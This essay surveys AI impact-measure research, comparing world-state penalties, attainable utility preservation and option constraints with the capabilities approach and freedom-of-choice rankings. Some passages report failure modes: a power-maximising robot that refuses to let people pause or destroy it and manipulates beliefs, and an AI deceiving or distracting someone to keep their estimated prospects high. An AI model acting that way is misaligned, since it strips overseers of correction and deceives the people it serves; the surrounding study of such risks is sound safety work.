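# Preserving human options, capabilities and empowerment instead of particular world states

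## Protecting what people can do rather than how things are

In AI safety research, an option constraint is a rule that limits how far an AI may reduce people's ability to do or reach things, whatever else it changes. Such rules are meant to prevent side effects, the damage a capable AI can do, while carrying out its task, to things its designers forgot to mention. A state constraint tries to prevent the same damage more literally, by limiting how far the world itself may move from some reference condition. Both kinds of rule compare the result of an action with a baseline, such as the world as it was at the start or as it would be if the AI did nothing. An option constraint compares option sets, which contain everything a person could choose or bring about from their present situation. Economists call these opportunity sets or menus.

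*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) develops a very pure form of the state constraint. The paper considers an AI with a harmless-sounding goal, such as making paperclips or filtering spam, and enough power to pursue it by seizing the Earth's resources or shutting down the internet. It proposes describing the world by millions or billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the rotational speed of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, rather than listing every harm to avoid. The AI then receives a penalty R = max |P(V | on) − P(V | off)|, where V runs over all combinations of values. R is the largest gap between how probable a combination is if someone switches the AI on and how probable it is if nobody does. Hardly any of these variables matters by itself, but the hope is that no AI could gain great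 power without disturbing some of them.

A rule that penalizes physical change can give very different results from a rule that penalizes lost ability. Suppose something jumbles a cluster of uninhabited stars so distant that nobody will ever reach them. The first rule penalizes this heavily because the physical change is enormous, but the second doesn't penalize it because nobody loses any ability. Now suppose someone changes the password to a woman's bank account, or locks the door while she is still in the room. The first rule barely penalizes this, since only a few bytes differ or a bolt has moved two centimetres, but the second penalizes it heavily because she cannot pay her rent or cannot leave.

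Large projects usually change both the landscape and people's prospects. For example, an AI planner might propose a dam in a valley where people can farm, fish, herd or trade. The dam would end fishing and herding but create nine new livelihoods. Any constraint on the valley's physical state that is strict enough to be useful would forbid the dam, because a lake would cover the pasture. A constraint that protects people's options would allow the dam if it only counted livelihoods, since the total would rise from four to eleven, but would forbid it if every existing livelihood had to remain available.

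### Turner's argument against world state

*World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* (TurnTrout, 2019) made the most direct case for leaving physical change out of the definition of impact. TurnTrout is the username of Alex Turner, then a graduate student at Oregon State University, and the post belongs to a series on why some events strike people as a big deal. An earlier post in the series, *Deducing Impact* (Turner, 2019), observed that the size of an event depends on who is judging it and where they are. A traffic jam matters to the commuter who is late, and an exploding sun matters to nearly anyone on Earth but not to an alien on a distant planet. It also depends on what people expected beforehand, so those who grew up believing the sun would explode would find it momentous to learn that it won't, while everyone else already assumed that.

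In the later post, Turner argues against the assumption that impact is mainly a matter of how much the state of the world changes. On that view, one could measure impact by changes in the positions of particles or in the identities of objects (a vase becomes a heap of shards). Turner had held the object version a year before. The first premise against it is that the size of a change does not determine how much it matters. The unreachable stars are Turner's example of a huge change that matters to nobody. Turner also lists events that matter a great deal but leave the world's objects much as they were, among them losing one's keys, failing a critical exam and being locked in a room.

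Turner also argues that people do not compute impact from their ontology, meaning their ideas about what kinds of thing the world contains. If they did, their sense of impact would either change when those ideas changed or stay fixed. If it changed, someone with no idea what anything is made of should be unsure how much a $20,000 bonus matters, but Turner predicts that the bonus would feel the same as ever. If it stayed fixed, someone who reads physics and concludes that love cannot exist, because there are only particles, should feel the weight of events just as before. But Turner went through such a crisis and remembers being unsure what was a big deal. On Turner's account, the crisis breaks the link between the new picture of the world and anything the person wants.

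The last premise is that, in Turner's view, preserving a vase or access to some state of the world is important because of what it means to someone, while the importance of people being able to get what they want needs no further explanation. So an event has impact on a person to the extent that it changes their attainable utility, which is how well they could do at a given goal if they pursued it from here on. An event must make a physical difference to change someone's attainable utility, but a physical difference is not enough.

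These premises are not equally strong. The examples of the stars and the locked room are hard to dispute, and they are enough to show that physical distance is a poor proxy for harm. The dilemma relies on a thought experiment and one person's memory. A commenter, jollybard, objected that a new ontology only translates "cat" and "vase" into other terms, so the world state remains well defined. Turner answered that the translation was a big part of the point. The argument from where explanations stop comes close to assuming its conclusion. In the comments on the preceding post in the series, *Attainable Utility Theory*, Turner agreed with a reader that the claim is "tautological" but defended it as a change of focus, because almost all earlier writers on impact had failed to acknowledge that people want an AI to leave them able to get what they want.

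Another commenter on that post offered a counterexample. An alien planet holds joy and suffering in amounts that exactly cancel, and nobody on Earth can affect it. One day, people learn that it has been vaporised. No human's prospects have changed, yet the news feels like a big deal. Turner replied that to him it would feel like learning a new fact. Their different reactions don't settle much. However, the aliens lost every option they had, and the event looks neutral only because the calculation leaves them out.

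In the thread under the world-state post, Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, raised a more practical objection. He asked why anyone should study what people mean by "impact" when they could collect cases of AI systems behaving badly and generalise from those. Turner replied that the choice was mostly about how to present the ideas, and that arguing from test cases before knowing what one wants tends to mix separate concerns. Filan's objection still has force, because the post describes how people judge events, which does not by itself show that an AI should be built around the same judgement.

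The commenter riceissa argued that an AI seems to need a detailed grasp of human values and concepts to know whether an action reduces what people can achieve, whereas anyone can compute a change of state. riceissa also asked what the constraint would add if researchers could teach an AI human values. Matthew Barnett replied that the constraint requires less accuracy. An AI that maximises a slightly wrong goal may be catastrophic, while an AI that protects people's ability to pursue a slightly wrong list of goals probably also protects their ability to pursue the right ones. This is plausible where goals depend on shared means, such as money, health and freedom of movement, but less so for a goal with special requirements, such as herding that depends on a particular pasture.

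In a comment that drew no reply, Ricardo Meneghin defended world state on different grounds. He argued that useful agents represent what matters rather than every atom, so an AI for which humans are important enough to be obstacles will already give them a lot of weight in its world model. Changes in that model would then be a sensible measure of change. But an AI can model people in detail because they might get in its way. Such a model might record exactly where the woman is standing and give no special weight to the locked door.

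johnswentworth raised the most damaging objection. People's goals refer to things in their own picture of the world, and some of those things do not exist. Someone may want ghosts to be happy, for example. An AI that must preserve how well people believe they could do can comply by deceiving them, but if it must preserve how well they could really do, nobody can say what that means for ghosts. Turner agreed and added a worse case, in which the AI distracts a person who is about to drive off a cliff, because realising the danger would lower their estimate of their prospects. Turner conceded that the formalism was not good enough to serve as an explicit objective. The practical method was intended to be more modest, penalising behaviour that disempowers people catastrophically without actively trying to empower them.

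### The vocabulary of decision processes

Most formal versions of these ideas use the Markov decision process, a standard model of an agent that acts step by step. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the usual definition. A state is a full description of the situation at one moment. In each state the agent takes an action, and the model gives the probability of each state that might follow. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. A reward is a number the agent receives for taking an action in a state. Designers use rewards to express the task. Discounting makes later rewards count for less by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1.

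In a 2021 interview with Turner on the podcast AXRP, Filan defined the Q-value of an action in a state as how well you can achieve your goal if you take that action there. For example, a fisher in the valley might have a torn net, a reward of 10 for landing one catch, and a discount factor of γ = 0.9 per day. Mending the net today allows a catch tomorrow, so mending has a Q-value of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Idling today delays the catch by another day, so it has a Q-value of 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Once the dam has ended fishing, every action has a Q-value of 0. The fisher's goal hasn't changed, but their attainable utility for it, which is the best Q-value available, has dropped from 9 to 0.

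### Constraint and objective

An option constraint tells an AI not to reduce people's options while it does some other task. One can instead make it the AI's task to increase those options as much as it can. A planner under the constraint looks for a way to supply the valley with electricity without reducing what its people can do, while a planner told to increase their options has a reason to propose dams even if nobody asked for them.

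Researchers have mostly studied human power as an objective for AI to maximise, rather than as a constraint on how it pursues other goals. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, build a measure of people's long-term power to attain a wide range of goals, and they mention both uses. As a constraint, the measure would let a robot pursue something else provided the measure never falls, but they warn that this condition may be impossible to meet. They then analyse only robots that softly maximise the measure, which favour higher-scoring actions without always taking the top one. An earlier paper on such metrics, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), tested soft maximisation in a gridworld, a simulated world made of a few squares. Both papers list possible results of maximising, including a robot that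 sometimes refuses to let people pause or destroy it and one that manipulates what people believe. An AI that only has to keep people's power above a floor gains nothing by pushing it ever higher, so these results shouldn't be read as predictions about a constraint. The main exception to the focus on maximising is attainable utility preservation, which Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents as a way to pursue one reward while preserving the ability to pursue others.

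A designer who chooses a constraint has to decide how strict it should be. Krakovna and colleagues compare a robot that might break a vase while crossing a room with a robot that has to make an omelette. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable protects the vase, but it also forbids breaking the eggs, so the second robot can't do its task. They prefer a penalty, where the agent receives r − β·d. Here r is the task reward, d is the deviation from the baseline, and β sets how heavily deviation is penalized. With a suitable β, the agent will break eggs to make an omelette but won't break a vase to save a few steps.

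A planner will accept a penalty if a large enough reward outweighs it. If β·d for the dam comes to 50, a planner that expects a reward of 60 builds it. To prevent this, Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on the task reward and left the penalty unbounded. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) proves a related result. A fixed penalty can work when the agent's own values are bounded and the penalty is large enough, but for arbitrary values only a veto on actions works. In Balogh's small simulated world, an agent can bring water to thirsty people or pursue its own task. Every action has an acceptability score between 0 and 1, and the agent may choose only among actions that score at least ½. If none does, it must take one with the highest score. This fallback ensures that the agent always has a permitted action, which is one way to avoid the impossible condition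 that worries Heitzig and Potham. However, Balogh's score measures harm to the recipient, and nobody has shown that a score for lost options could be made reliable enough to base a veto on.

### Four questions for any option constraint

The review *Low impact agency* (2023) divides the problem of limiting an AI's impact into three parts: a default world for comparison, a measure of impact, and a model that predicts what an action will do. A constraint that protects people's options needs all three. Even with a predictive model, its designer still has to decide whose options to protect, what counts as an option, how to compare one set of options with another, and what baseline to use.

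Protecting options raises the question of whose options to protect, which a state constraint can avoid because it need not mention people. The question is pressing for the dam, because the herders who lose their pasture may not be the people who take up the new livelihoods. It arises even for attainable utility preservation. On AXRP, Filan pointed out that a broken vase seems to be a loss to the human, and asked why Turner measured the robot's abilities instead. Turner said that a human's possible actions are hard to quantify. He added that if the robot stays able to do the right thing, and people stay able to correct it, there is a limit to how much they can lose. That argument depends mostly on people staying able to correct the robot. Heitzig and Potham likewise criticise earlier measures for taking the agent's perspective.

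An option could be a livelihood, as in the simple count of four against eleven, or something a livelihood provides, such as having enough to eat. An occupation that is open to the herders on paper, but that none of them has the training to enter, might or might not count. The problem with the ghosts also arises here, since people can be wrong about what they are able to do.

Two sets of options are easy to compare when one contains everything in the other. The dam is a harder case because the town would gain nine livelihoods but lose two others. To call the new set larger or smaller, someone has to decide whether all livelihoods count equally and whether gains can make up for losses at all.

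Changing the baseline alone can change whether an action counts as harmful. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a conveyor belt that carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person. An AI that is penalised for every departure from the starting state has a reason to take the dish off the belt, because eating sushi is irreversible. It no longer has that reason if the comparison is with what would have happened had it done nothing. In the valley, suppose the fish would have died out within ten years anyway. If the baseline is the town as it is today, the planner is held responsible for the end of fishing, and it also has a reason to stop a herder from selling the last of the herd. With inaction as the baseline, it is responsible only for the years of fishing lost to the dam and has no reason to prevent the sale.

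## The capabilities approach in welfare economics

The capabilities approach is a way of judging how well off people are by what they are able to do and be. The economist Amartya Sen introduced it in 1979, and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum later built a theory of basic justice on it. They were writing about poverty and social policy, but a designer who wants to preserve people's options faces much the same problem in deciding what counts as an option.

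In *Equality of What?*, Sen (1979) asked what egalitarians should equalize. The leading answers were satisfaction and resources, and Sen used the case of a disabled man to argue against both. Suppose the man gets half as much satisfaction from any income as his neighbour does. A utilitarian, who wants the largest total satisfaction, divides the money so that an extra pound would add the same amount for either of them. If satisfaction rises with the square root of income, the man receives £20 of every £100 and his neighbour £80, even though the man already gets less satisfaction from the same income.

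Equalising satisfaction would give the man the larger share. But Sen then supposes that he is as satisfied as anyone else, because he has a cheerful temperament or expects little from life, so equal satisfaction gives no reason to help him either. The political philosopher John Rawls measured advantage by "primary goods" such as rights, opportunities, income and wealth. The man has as many of these as his neighbour, so Rawls's theory also gives no reason to help him. Sen found an element of "fetishism" in this theory, because it treats goods as the advantage itself and ignores what they do for the person who has them. If the man still has a claim to help, it must have some other basis, and Sen suggests that the basis is his inability to move about as other people can. Sen called abilities like moving about basic capabilities. His other examples were the abilities to meet one's nutritional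 needs, to be clothed and sheltered, and to take part in the life of the community.

Although the lecture is about how to share things out, its argument also applies to option constraints, which specify what an AI must leave intact. Suppose an AI's project causes a man to lose the use of his legs, but he keeps his money and stays cheerful. Under a rule that protects only resources or only satisfaction, he has lost nothing. The argument depends on the judgement that he has lost something, which a person who thinks only experience matters could deny. Sen offered basic capabilities as only a partial guide, and he also criticised Rawls for leaving happiness out altogether.

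### Functionings, capability sets and conversion factors

A functioning is a state or activity that a person actually achieves, such as being healthy or voting. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings they could achieve. *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing* (Foster, 2010) quotes a definition by Sen in which the capability set is a set of vectors, each describing one possible way of living. The combinations matter because a person may be able to achieve two functionings separately but not together. For example, a woman may be able to take a job in the city or look after her father in the village, but not both. A list of her abilities would include both options, but no single vector in her capability set would.

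*Creating Capabilities* (Nussbaum, 2011) uses an example of Sen's to separate functionings from capabilities. A person who is fasting and a person who is starving have the same nutritional functioning, but only the person who is fasting could eat. Nussbaum adds that options have value in themselves, and so rejects the tradition in economics that values a set of options by the best use anyone can make of it. Attainable utility for a single goal belongs to that tradition. If the goal is to go without food, the two people do equally well, and they differ only in how well they could do at other goals.

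What people can do with their possessions depends on conversion factors. Sen (1983), in *Poor, Relatively Speaking*, uses the example of a bicycle. The bicycle is a commodity that has the characteristic of providing transport. This gives its owner the capability to move about, which may in turn give pleasure. Sen locates the standard of living in the capability, because a person who owns a bicycle but cannot ride it may still be unable to get around. Ratti and Graves (2025), in *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, distinguish personal conversion factors, such as strength or literacy, from social ones, such as norms about who may go to school, and environmental ones, such as climate. A bicycle is far more useful in the Netherlands, which has cycle paths, than in a desert.

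London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, express this as b = f(x; s, c), where x is a person's resources, s is the conditions of their society, c is their own characteristics, and f is how they choose to use their resources. The result, b, is a vector of functionings. The person's freedom, Q, is the set of every b they could reach by choosing among the resources and uses available to them. They can't choose s or c at that moment, though both may change over the years.

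### Keeping the goods and losing the capability

The formula shows why protecting people's possessions is not enough, because an AI can leave x unchanged and still shrink Q by changing s or c. Sen's lecture on poverty contains several examples, although he used them to explain why poor people in rich countries need more goods than poor people elsewhere. Where most families own cars, public transport may be so bad that a family without one can hardly get around. When most households have freezers, shops may change in ways that make life harder for those without one. Sen also cites Adam Smith's observation that an eighteenth-century English labourer would be ashamed to appear in public without leather shoes. The clothes he needs to avoid shame depend on what everyone else is wearing.

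So an AI that gave cars to nine out of ten households could strand the tenth without changing anything it owns. London and Heidari describe a similar problem in the job market. As vacancies move online, a firm that controls access to them can demand sensitive personal data from applicants, who have the same skills as before but now need the firm's permission to use them.

Capabilities can also survive the loss of the goods that supported them. Someone whose bicycle is stolen can still get to work if there is a bus. A rule that protected calorie intake would have protected the wrong thing in the Indian state of Kerala, where Sen reports that people had the country's lowest average calorie intake and also its greatest longevity. He attributes this partly to the even distribution of food and to medical services, and partly to physical differences in how many calories people need.

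This suggests that the planner who wants to dam the valley should ask what fishing and herding do for people, rather than count livelihoods or preserve each one. Fishing and herding might provide food, an income, company and a respected place in the town. If the new occupations provide all of that, the dam may leave everyone's capabilities intact even though two ways of life have gone.

New options add to people's capabilities only if those people can take them up. Nussbaum distinguishes internal capabilities, a person's developed skills and traits, from combined capabilities, which also require conditions in which the person can use them. Opening nine occupations to a town of herders adds nothing to their combined capabilities if none of them has the training to enter one. Nussbaum also notes that people can lose an internal capability if they have no chance to exercise it. If a planner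 floods the town's pasture for fifteen years and then drains it, the grass may grow back, but nobody under thirty may know how to keep a herd.

### The dispute over a list

Nobody can protect every capability. Nussbaum's answer is a list of ten that a just society must secure for each of its members.

| Central capability | What a person should be able to do |
|---|---|
| Life | Live to the end of a life of normal length |
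| Bodily health | Have good health, adequate food and shelter |
| Bodily integrity | Move about freely, be safe from assault, make their own sexual and reproductive choices |
| Senses, imagination and thought | Use their mind, with an adequate education and freedom of expression |
| Emotions | Love, grieve and form attachments without overwhelming fear |
| Practical reason | Form an idea of a good life and plan their own |
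| Affiliation | Live with others and have their respect as an equal |
| Other species | Live in relation to animals, plants and nature |
| Play | Laugh, play and enjoy recreation |
| Control over one's environment | Take part in politics, hold property and seek work on equal terms |

Each capability has a threshold, and a society falls short of justice if it leaves anyone below one of these thresholds. In *Capabilities as Fundamental Entitlements*, Nussbaum (2003) argues that the approach is too vague to guide anyone without a list of capabilities. Some freedoms limit others, some are trivial and some are bad, so a general instruction to promote freedom doesn't settle which freedoms to promote. Ratti and Graves give becoming a hitman as an example of a capability that nobody needs to protect.

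Sen refuses to draw up a fixed list of capabilities, although he treats health and education as especially important. In the 1979 lecture he argued that any use of the idea would depend on the culture, particularly in how much weight each capability receives. He has since argued that the right selection depends on its purpose, and that a society should make it through public discussion rather than leave it to theorists alone.

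The two positions are closer than they look, because Nussbaum treats the list as open to revision and expects each society to work out the details. The difference still matters for an AI, because an auditor can check it against a published list. Without a list, the AI has to infer which capabilities a society considers important, perhaps before the society has discussed them. But if a company writes a list into a widely used system, it decides the matter for millions of people who had no say, which is what worries Sen. The best arrangement is probably a list that the affected public draws up and can change, but this only works if the planner waits for the public to draw it up.

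Thresholds also affect what form a constraint can take. Nussbaum argues that the ten capabilities can't be reduced to a single scale without distortion, so more play can't make up for worse health. A penalty of the form r − β·d needs such a scale because d is a single number, but a rule that forbids pushing anyone below a threshold doesn't. Ratti and Graves object that it isn't clear where Nussbaum's thresholds lie. Such a rule also gives little protection against losses that leave people above the thresholds. A concert pianist who loses the fine control of her hands might still be above all ten, despite losing most of what she had planned to do with her life.

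### Paternalism and adaptive preferences

Any list of important capabilities invites the objection that its authors are telling other people how to live. Nussbaum's main reply is that the list protects opportunities, which people may leave unused. A government that secures the capability for health still lets its citizens eat badly. Nussbaum and Sen disagree here with the philosopher Richard Arneson, who has defended policies that push people into healthy lives.

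Nussbaum allows exceptions. Children have to go to school because adult capabilities depend on it, and a government may not offer people the option of selling their claim to respectful treatment. The approach also forbids slavery, even by voluntary contract. Nussbaum acknowledges that people can reasonably disagree about whether someone may do things that destroy their own capabilities, such as selling organs, using hard drugs or taking up very dangerous sports.

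These last cases are awkward for an AI instructed to keep people's capabilities from falling. The AI has a reason to stop a mountaineer from climbing if its baseline is the present situation, but not if its baseline is what would happen if it did nothing. The same is true of the herder who wants to sell the last of the herd. Using the inaction baseline removes much of the paternalism, but leaves open whether the AI may help the mountaineer climb, for example by selling her the rope.

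People's wishes also adjust to their circumstances. Economists and philosophers call the results adaptive preferences. Nussbaum, following Sen, discusses women who have got used to second-class status and report that they are content with it. Anyone who measures progress by reported satisfaction will then conclude that little needs to change, so this measure favours the status quo.

An AI required to keep people satisfied could still fail them by taking things from those who have learned to expect little, since they would hardly complain. It could also make up for any loss by lowering people's expectations, which may be much easier than replacing what they lost. Capabilities are harder to fake, because the man in Sen's example still cannot walk, however cheerful he becomes.

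This is a good reason to protect capabilities, but it makes the paternalism objection harder to answer. If deprivation can produce contentment, someone has to judge when it has, and they might attribute even the herder's love of herding to deprivation. In 1979, Sen objected to treating satisfaction as the only relevant information, which leaves room for a compromise. A designer could treat complaints as evidence that something has gone wrong without concluding from a lack of complaints that all is well.

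### Secure capabilities and losses that spread

People also need to rely on what they have. The political philosophers Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit argue in *Disadvantage* (2007) that a person who could lose their home or job in any month is badly off even in the months when they keep both. Insecurity makes it hard to plan, and it can push people into risking one functioning to protect another, as when someone takes dangerous work to pay the rent. On this view, Nussbaum's thresholds would have to apply to what people can count on having next year as well as what they have now.

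A constraint that compares capability sets at a single moment misses whether people have become dependent on the planner. Suppose a dam floods the road to a clinic, and the planner replaces the road with a free service of self-driving boats. Everyone can still see a doctor, but only for as long as the planner keeps the boats running. London and Heidari similarly observe that once people depend on an AI system for something essential, any fault in it threatens their freedom.

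Wolff and de-Shalit also show that losses tend to cluster. They call a disadvantage corrosive if it leads to others, and a functioning fertile if having it helps to secure others. The woman who cannot get into her bank account may lose her flat because of the missed rent, and then her job because she has no address. Having friends and relatives nearby is fertile, since they can lend her money or a spare room. A constraint that gave each capability equal weight would count the password as one small loss. If a designer can strictly protect only a few capabilities, the obvious ones to start with are those whose loss leads to other losses, although these will differ from one town to the next.

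### Capability standards for AI systems

London and Heidari have done the most to turn the approach into a formal standard for AI. Besides the freedom set Q, they define Q*, which contains only the lives in Q that meet a minimum level for every basic capability, with Nussbaum's ten as an example list. They also give each person a function v that scores a life separately on each of that person's own goals. M(Q, v) is the set of the person's best available lives, those for which no other life in Q scores at least as high on every goal and higher on at least one.

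They then state two conditions that an AI's effect on a person must meet to be morally permissible:

1. If Q* contained at least one life before, it still does afterwards.
2. For every life in M(Q, v), the person can afterwards reach some life that scores at least as high on every goal.

The second condition comes close to being an option constraint, and it can treat neighbours differently. Suppose one herder cares about income and about living with animals. Herding scores (4, 9) for him, trading (7, 1) and fishing (3, 2). Herding and trading are his best lives, and fishing isn't among them because herding beats it on both goals. For him, the condition allows the dam to end fishing but not herding, because a job at the dam that scores (9, 2) can't replace herding's higher score for living with animals. His neighbour cares about income and time with her family, so herding scores (4, 6) for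 her and trading (7, 3). A job at the dam that scores (7, 6) is at least as good as either on both goals, so she has no complaint if it replaces them.

The first condition is too weak by itself to constrain a powerful planner, since it allows the planner to reduce a person's acceptable lives from a thousand to one. London and Heidari also let the minimum levels vary with a person's characteristics, to allow for disabilities so severe that some levels are out of reach. If the planner applies the levels that fit the person after its action, it could injure someone and then have a lower standard to meet. Fixing the levels beforehand would prevent this. Nussbaum avoids the problem by setting the same goal for everyone, even if some people need a guardian to exercise certain capabilities for them.

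The second condition, by contrast, is too broad. It covers anything another person or an AI does that changes someone's resources, characteristics or social conditions. Taken literally, it forbids opening a second bakery in a town if the first baker will never do as well again. It also inherits the problem of adaptive preferences, because a girl who has never imagined going to school would not rank any life with schooling among her best. Closing the school would then satisfy the second condition, and only the first could rule it out.

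The same definitions let London and Heidari separate trivial benefits from real assistance, which counting new options alone would not do. A smart speaker that plays music adds something to Q, but for most people it improves neither their basic capabilities nor their best lives. A system that plans meals and shopping for someone in the early stages of cognitive decline may improve both, because it helps them keep living independently.

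Ratti and Graves use the approach to audit AI systems in medicine. They mainly ask which conversion factors developers have assumed users have. They discuss a widely used algorithm that predicted patients' health risks from past spending on their care and wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick White patients. Spending is a reasonable sign of need only among people who can get care. They also imagine a system that selects diabetic patients for home-delivered meals, which are of little use to someone without a freezer or a microwave. In the audit they propose, developers document how they built the system, and software flags the passages relevant to conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists then interpret the flagged passages and discuss changes with the developers.

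*Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025) uses the approach to illustrate different jobs that ethics can do. It can supply outside standards for judging an AI system's purpose, as in a 2019 United Nations roadmap that ties AI to development goals and human rights. It can also guide choices about data and metrics inside the system. In all of this work, people apply the standard. London and Heidari say they don't currently intend anyone to automate compliance with their conditions, and they expect serious technical and ethical difficulties in trying to do so.

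### What a machine would have to know

An autonomous planner required to preserve people's options would have to assess those options automatically, and much of the necessary information is hard to observe. An observer can often see a person's functionings but not the alternatives the person turned down. A record of food intake, for example, looks the same whether someone is fasting or starving. Nussbaum concedes that researchers usually have to infer capabilities from functionings, such as by treating turnout as a sign that people can vote, even though some who stayed home could have voted too.

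The planner would also need to understand local norms. Smith's labourer has perfectly good clothes by Roman standards, and a physical description of them wouldn't show that he will be ashamed to go out in them. Books and websites contain plenty of general knowledge about such norms, so a system trained on human writing may have a lot of it. It would be harder to learn what a particular activity means to a particular person. London and Heidari mention that camping and fishing may be part of the point of life for one person, but only one of many ways to enjoy nature for another. These two people could behave identically for years, and the difference might show only if they lost access to the lake where they fish.

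People's choices are an imperfect guide to this, because London and Heidari separate a person's considered values from the passing preferences they sometimes act on. Their example is a man so absorbed in conversation that he boards a downtown train when he meant to go uptown, and a friend who drags him off. They think this kind of interference is justified only if four things hold:

- the friend knows what the man would choose if he were thinking clearly;
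- the man is unaware of some fact that would change his mind;
- there is no time to tell him;
- the means are proportionate.

They accept software that blocks late-night messages when its owner is drunk, because the owner installed it while sober. But they warn that outsiders will often misjudge a person's values, and that such mistakes restrict people's freedom for no benefit.

riceissa's objection to Turner, that an AI would need a detailed grasp of human values, therefore applies especially to the second of London and Heidari's conditions. The first requires less of this knowledge, because nearly everyone needs food, shelter and medical care whatever their plans. A planner with no insight into anyone's values could still work out that flooding the only road to the clinic is dangerous. But it would have to ask the herder whether he could be happy without a herd, and then consider how far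 his answer reflects what he has learned to expect.

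## How options are counted

A planner could know everything each person in the valley is able to do and still not know whether the dam leaves them with more options or fewer. Counting gives an easy answer, because eleven livelihoods are more than four. Since 1990, economists and philosophers have asked what could justify such a count and whether anything better could replace it. They look for a way to rank menus, or option sets, by how much freedom of choice each one offers.

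### The counting theorem

Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, proposed three axioms, or conditions that a ranking should meet:

1. No choice: any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom, because neither offers a choice.
2. Growth: a menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
3. Independence: adding the same new option to two menus, or removing it again, never changes how they compare.

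Pattanaik and Xu proved that only one consistent ranking meets all three conditions, and it ranks sets by the number of options they contain. None of the conditions looks demanding, at least if one ignores the burden of choosing among too many things.

The proof first shows that menus of equal size tie, such as {a, b} and {c, d}. By the no-choice axiom, {a} ties with {c}. Adding b to both preserves the tie, so {a, b} ties with {b, c}. Similarly, {b} ties with {d}, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} ties with {c, d}. Therefore {a, b} ties with {c, d}. Swapping options one at a time in this way works for menus of any size. The proof then shows that larger menus beat smaller ones. By the growth axiom, {a, b} beats {a}, and adding c to both shows that {a, b, c} beats {a, c}. Since {a, c} ties with every other pair, any three options beat any two. Repeating this step extends the result to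 larger menus.

Pattanaik and Xu called this way of ranking menus "naive". According to van Hees (2004), in *Freedom of choice and diversity of options* (*Social Choice and Welfare*), they regarded their theorem as a sort of impossibility result. If such plausible axioms lead to such a crude rule, at least one of them must be rejected. In their example, one person can travel only by train and another only in a blue car, so by the no-choice axiom they are equally free. If both are then given the use of a red car, they are still equally free by independence, although the first can choose between a train and a car and the second only between two colours of car.

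Pattanaik and Xu blamed independence, because it ignores whether a new option resembles something already on the menu. Foster instead blames the no-choice axiom. He weakens the growth axiom so that a second option may leave freedom unchanged, and he applies independence only to adding options. The rankings that satisfy these weaker axioms still count options, but they may stop counting at a cap. With a cap of three, a menu of three ties with a menu of three hundred, so a planner could take away all but three of a person's options without lowering the menu's rank. As long as the no-choice axiom stays, no ranking of this kind can depend on what the options are.

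Economists who agreed with Pattanaik and Xu's diagnosis tried to measure how different the options on a menu are. Those who objected to the no-choice axiom took people's preferences into account.

### Measuring how different the options are

A simple way to measure variety is to sort the options on a menu into groups of similar ones and count the groups. Pattanaik and Xu developed a rule of this kind in 2000. It handles the travel example correctly, because the two cars form one group and the train forms another. But it ignores degrees of similarity. Van Hees points out that a blue train and a red bus make two groups, and so do a blue train and a glass of red wine, although a train has far more in common with a bus than with a drink.

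Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, use finer information, a ranking of all pairs of options by how dissimilar they are. Their axioms lead to a rule that compares menus by the most dissimilar pair on each, but they also give a counterexample. If walking and taking the train are the two most dissimilar ways of getting from one city to another, a menu with only those two ties with a menu that also includes a car and a bicycle. A planner could therefore confiscate every car and bicycle without lowering the menu's ranking. Bervoets and Gravel suggest breaking ties by the next most dissimilar pair, which would register this loss. However, the other pairs would matter only in a tie, so a planner that slightly increased the greatest dissimilarity could still remove every option in between.

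Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, proposed comparing menus by their range. Options are points in a space, and a menu's range is its convex hull, the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points. Van Hees tests this on freedom of speech, with opinions arranged on a line from left to right. By this measure, a country that allows only the two most extreme opinions offers as much freedom as one that also allows many moderate ones, and more than one that allows everything except the far right. Klemisch-Ahlert accepted the tie, arguing that freedom of speech depends mainly on which extreme opinions people may express, though few people with moderate opinions would agree.

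Van Hees then tried to repair the independence axiom. His revised axiom uses the distance from an option to a menu, which is the distance to the nearest option on that menu. Suppose two menus offer equal freedom and someone adds the same option to both. The menu farther from the new option then offers more freedom, and if both are equally far from it, they still offer equal freedom. If one menu already offers more freedom, it continues to do so as long as the new option is at least as far from it as from the other menu.

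This version leads to a contradiction once there are four equally spaced options. One of van Hees's examples is a set of holidays in Greece that differ only in length. Here the options are holidays of 1, 2, 3 and 4 weeks. By the no-choice axiom, {1} ties with {4}. The next step is to add the two middle options to both menus, in either order.

| Step | Menu that began as {1} | Menu that began as {4} | Result |
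|---|---|---|---|
| Add 3 | {1, 3}: 3 was 2 weeks away | {3, 4}: 3 was 1 week away | {1, 3} is ahead |
| Then add 2 | {1, 2, 3}: 2 was 1 week away | {2, 3, 4}: 2 was 1 week away | {1, 2, 3} stays ahead |
| Start again and add 2 | {1, 2}: 2 was 1 week away | {2, 4}: 2 was 2 weeks away | {2, 4} is ahead |
| Then add 3 | {1, 2, 3}: 3 was 1 week away | {2, 3, 4}: 3 was 1 week away | {2, 3, 4} stays ahead |

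Depending on the order, {1, 2, 3} offers either more freedom than {2, 3, 4} or less. So no ranking can satisfy both axioms, even if it leaves some menus unranked.

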